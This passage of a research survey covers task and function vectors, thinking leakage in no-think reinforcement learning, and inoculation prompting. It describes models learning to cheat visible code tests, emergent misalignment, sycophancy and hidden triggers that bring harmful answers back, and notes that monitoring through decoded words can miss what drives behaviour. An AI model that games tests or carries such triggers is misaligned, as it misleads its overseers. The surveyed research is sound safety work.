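If the vector represents the task, the model should now answer "Yellow". Across 18 tasks and seven models, patched runs kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or the vector, the models reached 10 to 20 per cent.

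Hendel and colleagues also created conflicts by leaving the examples for one task in the prompt and inserting the vector for another.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, normal run (%) | Accuracy on the vector's task, patched run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92 | 77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95 | 78 |
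| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96 | 95 |

The later layers still had access to the examples, but the vector usually determined the task.

The vector is therefore enough to select one of these tasks, although the model may also represent the task elsewhere. Every answer was a single token. Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the model forms the vector, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples.

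### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues used a five-step method to look for the attention heads that carry this information.

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "France" might come with "Tokyo". The examples no longer show the task, and the model often fails.
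3. In a shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer,

   effect = p(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct | shuffled prompt).

4. Average the effects over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers kept 10 of 448 heads.
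5. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

The researchers add a function vector to the activation at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers, whereas a task vector replaces an activation. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, in per cent.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
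|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". Sometimes it also translated the rest of the sentence, which is a side effect if only one word was meant to be in French.

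Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic, but this does not work for every combination of tasks. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, researchers took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The model got 60 per cent right with this sum, against 32 per cent with ten examples in the prompt and 15 per cent with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task. For translating the last word into French, the model got only 6 per cent right with the corresponding sum, against 45 per cent with examples in the prompt.

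Researchers can try to read such a vector with the logit lens, which converts it into a score for every token, as the model's final step does with the last activation. The function vector for plurals gave plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks", and the one for antonyms gave words like "lesser" and "negate", but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. The words also leave out much of what makes the vector work. When Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match the antonym vector's top 100 words, it reached only 4.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, later found that even vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of tokens.

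### Do instructions and examples use the same heads?

Both methods start from examples, but most users write instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task: tokens sampled from the model, passages of real text, or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

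However, the vectors came from mostly different heads. The 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for examples shared only 4 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. This is still more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that the two carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

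Their method might miss one because it tests heads individually. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that parts of a task representation can have more effect together than separately. They used pairs of instructions that apply to the same word, such as naming an animal's typical colour and answering whether it can fly. They saved the activation at the last token of the instruction, before the animal's name, and inserted it into a run without the instruction. This made the correct answer rank higher, so the model had evidently represented the task before it processed the animal.

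Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching two layers at once helped more than the sum of the two separate effects. Testing components one at a time can therefore undervalue those that work mainly in combination. They combined layers, not heads, so it isn't certain that this problem affected the head rankings. They also found that the early representation influences which pathways the later layers use, so they call it a "circuit selector".

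### Heads whose output names the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for common heads by decoding each head's output with the logit lens. Some outputs decoded to words that describe the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B gave "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is", and also for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word. For a prompt about which company makes a product, the same head gave "companies".

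They call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its ten most probable decoded tokens is on a list of words for the task. It qualifies for a style of prompt, either instructions or examples, if it qualifies for at least 10 per cent of the prompts in that style. To compare the two styles, the researchers used prompts that the model answered correctly.

The study covered 13 models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 17 simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals, translation and factual questions. The main results are for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and examples. Similar tasks also shared many heads, so this overlap alone doesn't show that a head's output carries the same information in both prompt styles.

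To test that, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, so that the average would represent the task rather than a particular answer. They scaled this average and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not produce capitals. The intervention recovered 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. For three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, it recovered 12 to 50 per cent.

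Lexical heads therefore account for most of the performance on some tasks and very little on others. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding of distinct heads. Few of Yang and colleagues' lexical heads were among the top 20 function-vector heads in the same model.

Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer, regardless of what its output decoded to. Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs decoded to task words, so they would have missed a head with a large effect but an unreadable output. A head that outputs task words might also have too small an effect by itself to reach Davidson and colleagues' top 20. A model can therefore use many of the same heads to produce task words for instructions and examples, while relying on different function-vector heads for each. The 73 per cent may also be somewhat high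 because Yang and colleagues searched for the same words in both styles.

### Why equivalent prompts give different results

Llama 3.1 8B was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others on the same set of antonyms. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to how strongly the prompt activates the lexical heads and to whether it also activates heads for another task.

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the task's lexical heads, and the heads' outputs were larger. Adding examples to a prompt usually increased both. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the size of their outputs.

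The researchers then took prompts that had failed and replaced the lexical heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts. When they scaled these averages up, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. They also tracked what they call retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". As they strengthened the lexical heads' outputs, more retrieval heads produced the right answer and contributed more to its score. The lexical heads seem to influence which fact about Japan the model retrieves.

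This is causal evidence that weak activation can contribute to failure, but the test was biased towards showing an improvement. It included only prompts that had already failed, so accuracy started at zero and could not fall. We don't know how many successful prompts the same scaling would have caused to fail.

Too much scaling harms the output. In a test on 164 programming problems, moderately strengthening the heads for "Python" made the model answer 90 per cent of JavaScript prompts in Python. At a higher setting, it only repeated the word "Python". Even at the moderate setting, the published example has the Python code inside comments in an unfinished JavaScript function, where it wouldn't run.

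A competing task can also weaken the intended one. In one prompt, the examples were "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and the question was "Bluesmobile". The intended answer was the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, so that example fits either task. Ambiguous examples like this made the lexical heads for "producer" less active and those for "country" more active than clear examples did.

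They found the same pattern in a task with lists of numbers, where the model had to infer that it should pick the even one:

- clear examples: [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4
- ambiguous examples: [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4

The model picked the even number 94 per cent of the time when given clear examples, but never when given ambiguous ones. In both ambiguous examples, however, the even number comes first, so "pick the first number" fits them just as well, and the model presumably followed that rule. If so, its answers were consistent with the examples but not with the rule the researchers intended. A similar problem arose in translation models when two rules fitted all of their training data.

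Yang and colleagues call their results on competing tasks initial evidence. They compared how active the heads were, which doesn't show that suppressing the competing heads would restore the intended answer.

### Can decoded words predict behaviour?

The criterion for a lexical head is lenient, since a head can qualify even if its output contains no task word in nine prompts out of ten. The match can also be questionable. The heads identified for picking even numbers decoded to words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which could describe a list of two numbers. However, fewer of these heads appeared with the ambiguous examples, and the length of the lists can't explain that. With instructions, a head might copy a word like "city" from the prompt, but copying can't explain why "cities" appears after examples that don't contain it.

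The choice of word list seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues found comparable heads when they had three other language models write the lists.

The absence of a decoded word is equally hard to interpret. Nadaf tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models, for a total of 72 combinations. In 10 of them, the vector could make the model perform the task even though the logit lens had not found the correct answer at any layer before the intervention. A small trained network recovered the answer from the activations in five of these 10 cases. Monitoring a model only through decoded words could therefore miss information that affects its behaviour.

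Lexical heads improve interpretability in the mechanistic sense, because they link a task to particular components and experiments confirm that those components have an effect. They help much less with prediction. A person who reads two antonym instructions can't tell which will activate the heads more strongly. A developer could measure the activation in an open model, but the published correlations don't show how well that would predict failures on new prompts, and for a one-word task it is easier to run the prompt and check the answer.

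It is also unclear whether the account extends to the instructions people use in practice. Yang and colleagues note that their tasks have simple names. "City" or "French" fits in a single token, but an instruction to summarise a contract for a tenant, with exceptions, does not. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six simpler instruction-following tasks and found that attention heads and other parts of the network played similar roles in each, but that the most important heads overlapped little between tasks.

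### The same head in different tasks

The same head may do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B three numbered facts about whether invented places were connected. Depending on the task, they instructed the models to report whether the connection in fact 1 or the one in fact 2 was present.

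The researchers subtracted the average activations for "fact 1" instructions from those for "fact 2" instructions. They added the difference early in the network when the prompt asked about fact 1, and subtracted it when the prompt asked about fact 2. Each model switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, and kept the right answer on all 512 prompts where both required the same answer. Random changes to the same activations didn't alter any answers.

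This is close to a clean switch, and it changed what individual heads responded to. The question in the prompt was still about fact 1, but fact 2's share of one later head's response rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. The head's weights were also unchanged, so its role depended on the task that the rest of the network was representing.

The heads the researchers examined also had little effect individually. Restoring one head's original output while leaving the rest of the edit in place reversed at most 1.6 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer scores. So for this task, the researchers could switch the setting by changing a direction in the activations, but a developer couldn't get the pluggable part that Chen and colleagues proposed by attaching or detaching one of these heads.

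## When later training changes what a signal does

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, whereas editing activations changes only a single run. Developers often fine-tune with only one kind of prompt. If the effect of a control signal depends on shared parameters, this training should also change what the model does under other signals.

Suppose one small training step raises the probability of an output y under signal c. The log-probability of another output y′ under another signal c′ then changes by about

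η · ⟨∇ log p_θ(y | c, x), ∇ log p_θ(y′ | c′, x′)⟩,

where η is the size of the step. Each gradient ∇ lists how much the log-probability would change with each parameter in θ, and the brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the two cases depended on separate parameters, the sum would be zero and training under c would have no effect under c′. When they share parameters, some spillover is likely, and experiments have to establish how much and in which direction.

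### Reinforcement learning in no-think mode

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They kept the models' thinking switch in no-think mode, where the template puts an empty reasoning block before the answer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the models in no-think mode on 90 problems from the AIME contest, with two answers per problem.

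The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, but its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Wang and colleagues had already found some leaked reasoning in the released models, and this training added much more. The model might have learned better ways to solve problems, or it might have started to use reasoning it already had in thinking mode, which Zhu and colleagues call thinking leakage.

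They measured the resemblance to thinking mode in two new ways. The think win rate uses the original model, p₀, as a fixed yardstick. For an answer y of n tokens, they calculated

score(y) = (1/n) · Σₜ [log p₀(yₜ | think, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | no-think, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

A high score means the original model would be more likely to write the text in thinking mode than in no-think mode. The think win rate is the probability that a random answer from the trained model scores higher than a random no-think answer from the original model, with ties counting as half. An unchanged model gets 50 per cent, and the original model's thinking text gets 100 per cent.

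The activation shift, α, measures the change inside the network. Let h(θ, mode) be the average activation at a middle layer while a model with parameters θ processes a fixed set of answers after the prompt for that mode. With θ₀ for the original parameters and θ₁ for the trained ones,

v = h(θ₀, think) − h(θ₀, no-think),

δ = h(θ₁, no-think) − h(θ₀, no-think),

α = ⟨δ, v⟩ / ‖v‖².

An α of 0 means that training moved the no-think activations no closer to thinking mode, and an α of 1 means that it moved them the full distance along that direction. The text is the same in every case, so longer answers alone can't produce the shift.

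| | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| "Wait" and similar words per answer, before → after | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate after training (%) | 94 | 86 | 84 |
| Activation shift α after training | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The trained models were still far from full thinking mode, in which the original models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and about 120 to 130 of these words. The 8B model's activations also moved by 0.58 times the length of v in directions unrelated to thinking mode, so training did more than make the two modes more similar.

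A model that had learned a new way to solve problems might also write longer answers and check its work more often, so Zhu and colleagues intervened on the weights, activations and attention heads.

### Scaling the weight update

Let W₀ be the original weights and ΔW the change that training made. Zhu and colleagues tested 8B models with the weights

W₀ + c · ΔW.

Setting c to 1 gives the trained model, and a larger c takes the same change further without more training. The experiments used the updates after 15 and 67 training steps. The table shows some of the results, all in no-think mode with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

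| Training steps | c | Accuracy | Average tokens | Answers finished within the limit (%) | Answers with a closing marker (%) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.19 | 3,500 | 100 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.68 | 18,900 | 68 | 19 | 0.96 |
| 67 | 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 100 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 67 | 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 90 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 82 | 51 | 1.25 |
| 67 | 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 34 | 41 | 1.55 |

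The closing marker is the token that ends a reasoning block. In no-think mode the template has already closed the block, and the original model never wrote the marker in 1,260 no-think answers. The scaled models began to write it without having opened a block, always once per answer. It typically came 91 per cent of the way through, close to the 92 per cent typical of the original model's thinking mode.

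The update after 15 steps is even stronger evidence of leakage. The model had barely improved by then, but multiplying the update by seven raised accuracy to 0.68. Fifteen steps can hardly have taught the model to solve two-thirds of the problems, so the update must have mostly given it access to an ability it already had.

No scaled model exceeded the original's accuracy of 0.74 in thinking mode. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence, because many of the scaled models' answers hit the token limit, which would lower accuracy whatever the source of the ability. The researchers also chose the scaling factors using the same 90 problems, so the peak of 0.72 may be slightly too high.

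### Exchanging part of the activations

The next experiment tested whether the trained 8B model's own gain depended on the difference between the modes. Zhu and colleagues ran the original model on the same text after the thinking prompt and after the no-think prompt, then compared the activations token by token at each layer. They kept the average difference and the seven directions with the most remaining variation. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and they call the subspace spanned by these eight directions the think subspace.

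While one model generated an answer, the other processed the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the first model's activation h_target with

h_target + QQᵀ(h_source − h_target),

where h_source is the other model's activation and the columns of Q are the eight directions. This exchanges the part of the activation within the subspace and leaves the rest alone. They did it in both directions and repeated it with two controls of the same size. One used the eight directions in which ordinary no-think activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and the other used random directions.

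| Part exchanged | Share of the accuracy gain removed from the trained model (%) | Share transferred to the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Think subspace | 75 | 50 |
| PCA subspace | 22 | 25 |
| Random subspace | −3 | 10 |

With the original model's values in the think subspace, the trained model's accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, and its answers shortened from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. The original model's accuracy was 0.189. The two effects don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because the subspace can interact with the trained model's other changes.

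Each condition had only 180 answers. The trained model got 44 right with the think subspace exchanged and 65 with the PCA subspace exchanged, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. In the transfer test, the counts were 54 and 44, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that the trained model depends on the think subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence that this subspace can transfer the gain to another model.

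Swapping the average difference alone removed only 22 per cent of the gain, so the mode isn't a single setting in the network. Zhu and colleagues also deleted the part of the weight update that writes directly into the think subspace, but this didn't undo the leakage, and accuracy barely changed (0.435, against 0.431 with the full update). Almost all of the shift came from the original weights processing slightly different inputs, as we would expect if a small earlier change redirected existing computation. They note, however, that new computation could look the same.

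### The heads that read the empty block

The empty reasoning block is four tokens long and can affect the rest of the answer only through attention. About 90 per cent of the attention heads gave these tokens less than 1 per cent of their attention. In the original model, Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5 per cent of heads that attended to these tokens most (58 heads in the 8B model) from attending to them.

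This produced an α of 0.78 in the 8B model, 0.88 in the 4B model and 0.66 in the smallest, without training. It also closed 72 to 77 per cent of the gap between the two modes' next-token probabilities. Blocking the same number of random heads gave an average α of at most 0.04. A small group of heads is therefore mainly responsible for keeping these models in no-think mode.

The change from reinforcement learning passes through some of the same heads. When the researchers gave the original 8B model the output of a single head from the trained one, this produced 44 per cent of the trained model's activation shift. In each of the three models, the three heads with the largest effects were all among the 5 per cent that attended most to the block, compared with an average of 0.1 for three heads chosen at random. The effects of individual heads aren't additive, so 44 per cent isn't that head's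 share of the total. The models processed recorded text without generating any, so the results concern the internal state and not accuracy.

### Why a reward for correct answers encourages thinking

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question five times. Each answer gets a reward r of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Training then weights it by its advantage,

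A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +1.79 and each wrong answer gets −0.45. If four are correct, each gets +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer to a hard question about four times as strongly as one to an easy question.

Correct answers to hard questions also read more like thinking. In groups with one correct answer, that answer scored higher than a randomly sampled answer 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent for correct answers in groups with four. Among answers to the same question, the think win rate was 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Rewarding correct answers can therefore reinforce thinking, even though the reward doesn't measure it.

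To see where this pushes the model, Zhu and colleagues took a single training step from the original 8B model, which raised α by 0.0075. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the step lowered α by 0.0022, and when they reinforced every answer equally, it raised α by only 0.0006. The movement towards thinking therefore depended on which answers training reinforced, but one step from the starting point can't show how much this contributed over the whole run.

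### How much of the gain is leakage?

Zhu and colleagues studied one model family on competition mathematics, with few answers per problem. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested a wider range of models and methods, with 16 answers to each of 120 competition problems. They trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another developer, in no-think mode, using reinforcement learning, ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning, or self-distillation.

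They calculated one direction from the original model's average activations in the two modes. They then subtracted from the trained model however much it had moved along that direction, and measured the

leakage ratio = (trained accuracy − accuracy after subtraction) / (trained accuracy − original accuracy).

In nine trained models that had improved while moving towards thinking mode, the ratio ranged from 0.42 to 0.79. It was about 0.5 for reinforcement learning and 0.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result is unsurprising because the training examples were long reasoning. Subtracting a random direction changed little. Two other models had become worse and moved away from thinking mode. Reversing their movement improved them, so the losses in the other nine probably weren't just damage from the intervention.

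The spillover was uneven. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, the average no-think activation had moved by 66 per cent of the original distance between the modes, while the average thinking activation had moved by only 10 per cent. A developer who tested only thinking mode would have noticed little change.

Neither study shows that the whole gain is leakage. Zhu and colleagues also pushed the original 8B model's activations towards thinking mode until it used words like "wait" about as often as the trained model. Its accuracy was then 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. Liu and Honavar found that pushing activations added 1.5 to 1.9 times as many such words per point of accuracy as training did. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the models to use their existing reasoning more efficiently. That helps anyone who wants accurate answers of moderate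 length, but it isn't the same as learning to solve problems without extended reasoning.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use the dependence between prompts and training deliberately, through inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the fine-tuning examples that requests a behaviour they don't want the model to learn, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it later replied without them, still often in Spanish.

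Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, which adds 4.6 to the loss. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the word adds only about 0.1, so training does little to make the model more likely to use Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so they remain surprising and the model still learns them.

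The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as code with security holes, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this after training on three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. For the insecure code, an instruction telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

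An experiment with invented associations supports the explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to reply in Spanish as "Bob" and in capitals as "Alice". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals with "You are Bob." in front. This prompt kept the model from picking up Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice." was less effective at keeping it from picking up capitals. The effect therefore depends partly on what the model has learned to associate with a prompt, which a developer can't tell from the wording.

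Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in four settings, including one where code passes a visible test without solving the problem. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the model, Qwen 2 base, cheat before training, yet inoculation still reduced the cheating it learned. The instructions may have made cheating somewhat more probable without making it the likely output, but this case shows that a prompt's visible effect doesn't always predict its effect in training.

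Small changes in wording also mattered. When the training data taught a model to agree with the user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Inoculation can also reduce an unwanted behaviour without producing the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, reports that inoculated models in its tests agreed less with users' false claims but rarely corrected them.

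### A second explanation

Part of the benefit of inoculation may come from training with a fixed prompt, regardless of its content. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven inoculation set-ups and found that a model can tie what it learns to an arbitrary training prompt and show less of it without that prompt. This effect, which they call conditionalisation, also weakens behaviour that developers want to keep. Rewording the training prompt from example to example reduces the problem.

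This can't be the whole explanation, because relevant prompts work better than irrelevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models. Prompts requesting the bad behaviour helped more than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained when the test included the inoculation prompt, so the models hadn't learned to confine all the bad behaviour to contexts containing that prompt.

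The two explanations imply different things about what the model retains. If the prompt makes the behaviour unsurprising, the model learns less of it overall. If the model instead ties the behaviour to the prompt, it learns both the behaviour and a new control signal for it.

### How far the separation holds

The separation can look almost perfect if researchers test models only with and without the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it.

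However, other prompts can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used this format. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name in at most 1 per cent of tests without a system prompt, but in close to 100 per cent with the training prompt.

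The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting point. When asked to be funny, some never gave the name and others gave it up to 90 per cent of the time. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, since only prompts very close to it brought the name back.

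A special token doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays confined to its intended context either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the context for unsafe behaviour. After the model was further fine-tuned on risky advice, prompts that resembled the training prompts raised its rate of harmful answers even without the token.

Training on answers closer to what a model would write itself seems to reduce harmful replies to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with a prompt that told it to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. Even with the same prompt in the test, the model gave harmful answers to 21.6 per cent of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if it had written them itself. When it had written them itself, prompts similar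 or opposite to the training prompt no longer caused any harmful answers. In a related test, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't help.

Including written reasoning helped more in DeepSeek-V3.1, where it lowered the rate under the training prompt from 18.4 per cent to 3.1 per cent. These differences may partly explain why inoculation has worked well in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which includes reasoning, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The tests behind that figure didn't include the inoculation prompt, so they don't measure how much misalignment the prompt would bring back.

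Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace the leaks to using one prompt for every example, which leaves it unclear when each behaviour should appear. They report that a stratified version narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour and better preserves the wanted behaviour.

### Signals that nobody designed

Fine-tuning can create such a trigger without any inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary, helpful chat. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of general questions unrelated to programming. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt required the answer to be written as a Python string. Code formatting had accompanied the bad examples in training and accidentally became a control signal.

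In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts have this effect. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against harmful advice or capital letters, then tested each with many system prompts. For every prompt, they compared the activation just before the answer with the average activation for the inoculated training examples. They also compared the wording of the prompts using a separate text model. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and the return of the behaviour.

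| Behaviour and model size | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capitals because an instruction to avoid them uses nearly the same words as an instruction to write them. The activations distinguished the two, but ordinary instruction following could explain some of this, since a model without inoculation would also write capitals on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that a proper test for hidden triggers should correct for each prompt's effect on the model before fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues' correlations lack this correction and don't establish that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

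Still, the pattern fits the thinking switch, where the evidence is causal. A prompt puts the network into an internal state, and the model's behaviour then depends on how training has shaped its response to that state and similar ones. Reinforcement learning moved the no-think state towards the thinking state, so the unchanged no-think signal began to produce some thinking behaviour. Inoculation relies on the default state being far enough from the state in training, and it can fail when a prompt produces a state in between. In both cases, either the signal's wording or its effect changed while the other stayed the same.

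Developers who fine-tune a model under one setting therefore need to test the others again. This is manageable when there are only two settings, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess which cues to test.

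## Building the setting into the parameters or the decoder

Settings share parameters however the prompt is worded, so training under one setting can change behaviour under another. Rather than rely on the prompt alone, developers can give a setting some weights of its own. They can also enforce part of a setting with software outside the model that blocks unwanted tokens as the model generates text.

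### Adapters and soft prompts

The least compute-intensive way to give a setting its own parameters is to leave the model fixed and train a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter. A soft prompt, which is even smaller, is a short sequence of vectors that takes the place of words in the input. Training adjusts the vectors directly, so they need not match any real words. Each of Radevski and colleagues' steering tokens is a soft prompt with a single vector. Adapters and soft prompts are both close to the pluggable configurations that Chen and colleagues called for.

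But storing a setting separately protects it only while the shared weights stay fixed, which is why ProQA's stored vectors didn't fully restore its performance. Separately trained parts also don't necessarily work together, as the merged adapters showed.

### Path-Lock Expert

In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the thinking and no-think modes much larger separate parts of the model. Several of these researchers had worked on the earlier Qwen3 study, which reduced leakage by changing the training data but didn't eliminate it.

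Each layer of a language model has an attention step and then a feed-forward block, which processes each token's activation separately. The feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the models they used. If h is the activation after the attention step, and we leave out some rescaling, an ordinary layer outputs h + F(h), where F is the feed-forward block. A Path-Lock layer outputs

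h + F_r(h), with r = 0 for no-think and r = 1 for thinking.

The method has four steps:

1. Copy the feed-forward block in every layer, so that each layer has two identical blocks. Attention and everything else stay shared.
2. Have software find the last "/think" or "/no_think" in the prompt and set r accordingly.
3. Keep r the same in every layer and for every token of the answer.
4. Fine-tune on examples of both modes. Each example updates the shared weights and the selected block, and leaves the other block alone.

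Before step 4 the switch does almost nothing, because the two blocks are the same. It gains its effect as training pulls them apart.

A simple calculation shows what sharing one block could cost. Suppose the no-think examples favour feed-forward weights β₀ and the thinking examples favour β₁. A shared block has to settle between them. If the loss near each optimum is a quadratic curve with the same curvature H, and the modes make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the training data, the compromise raises the loss by

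½ · π₀π₁ · (β₀ − β₁)ᵀ H (β₀ − β₁).

Suppose a single weight has best values of 0 and 2, with a curvature of 1 and equal shares. The shared block then ends up at 1, which adds 0.5 to the loss. This calculation holds attention fixed and covers only the training loss. A model with more parameters can always fit its training data at least as well, so experiments are needed to find out whether its answers are better.

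### What the separate blocks changed

In the best comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two models from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, one with separate blocks and one with the usual shared blocks. They used their earlier two-phase recipe for the shared-block model. Both models learned from the same 27,000 thinking examples and 27,000 direct answers. The table gives the results in no-think mode.

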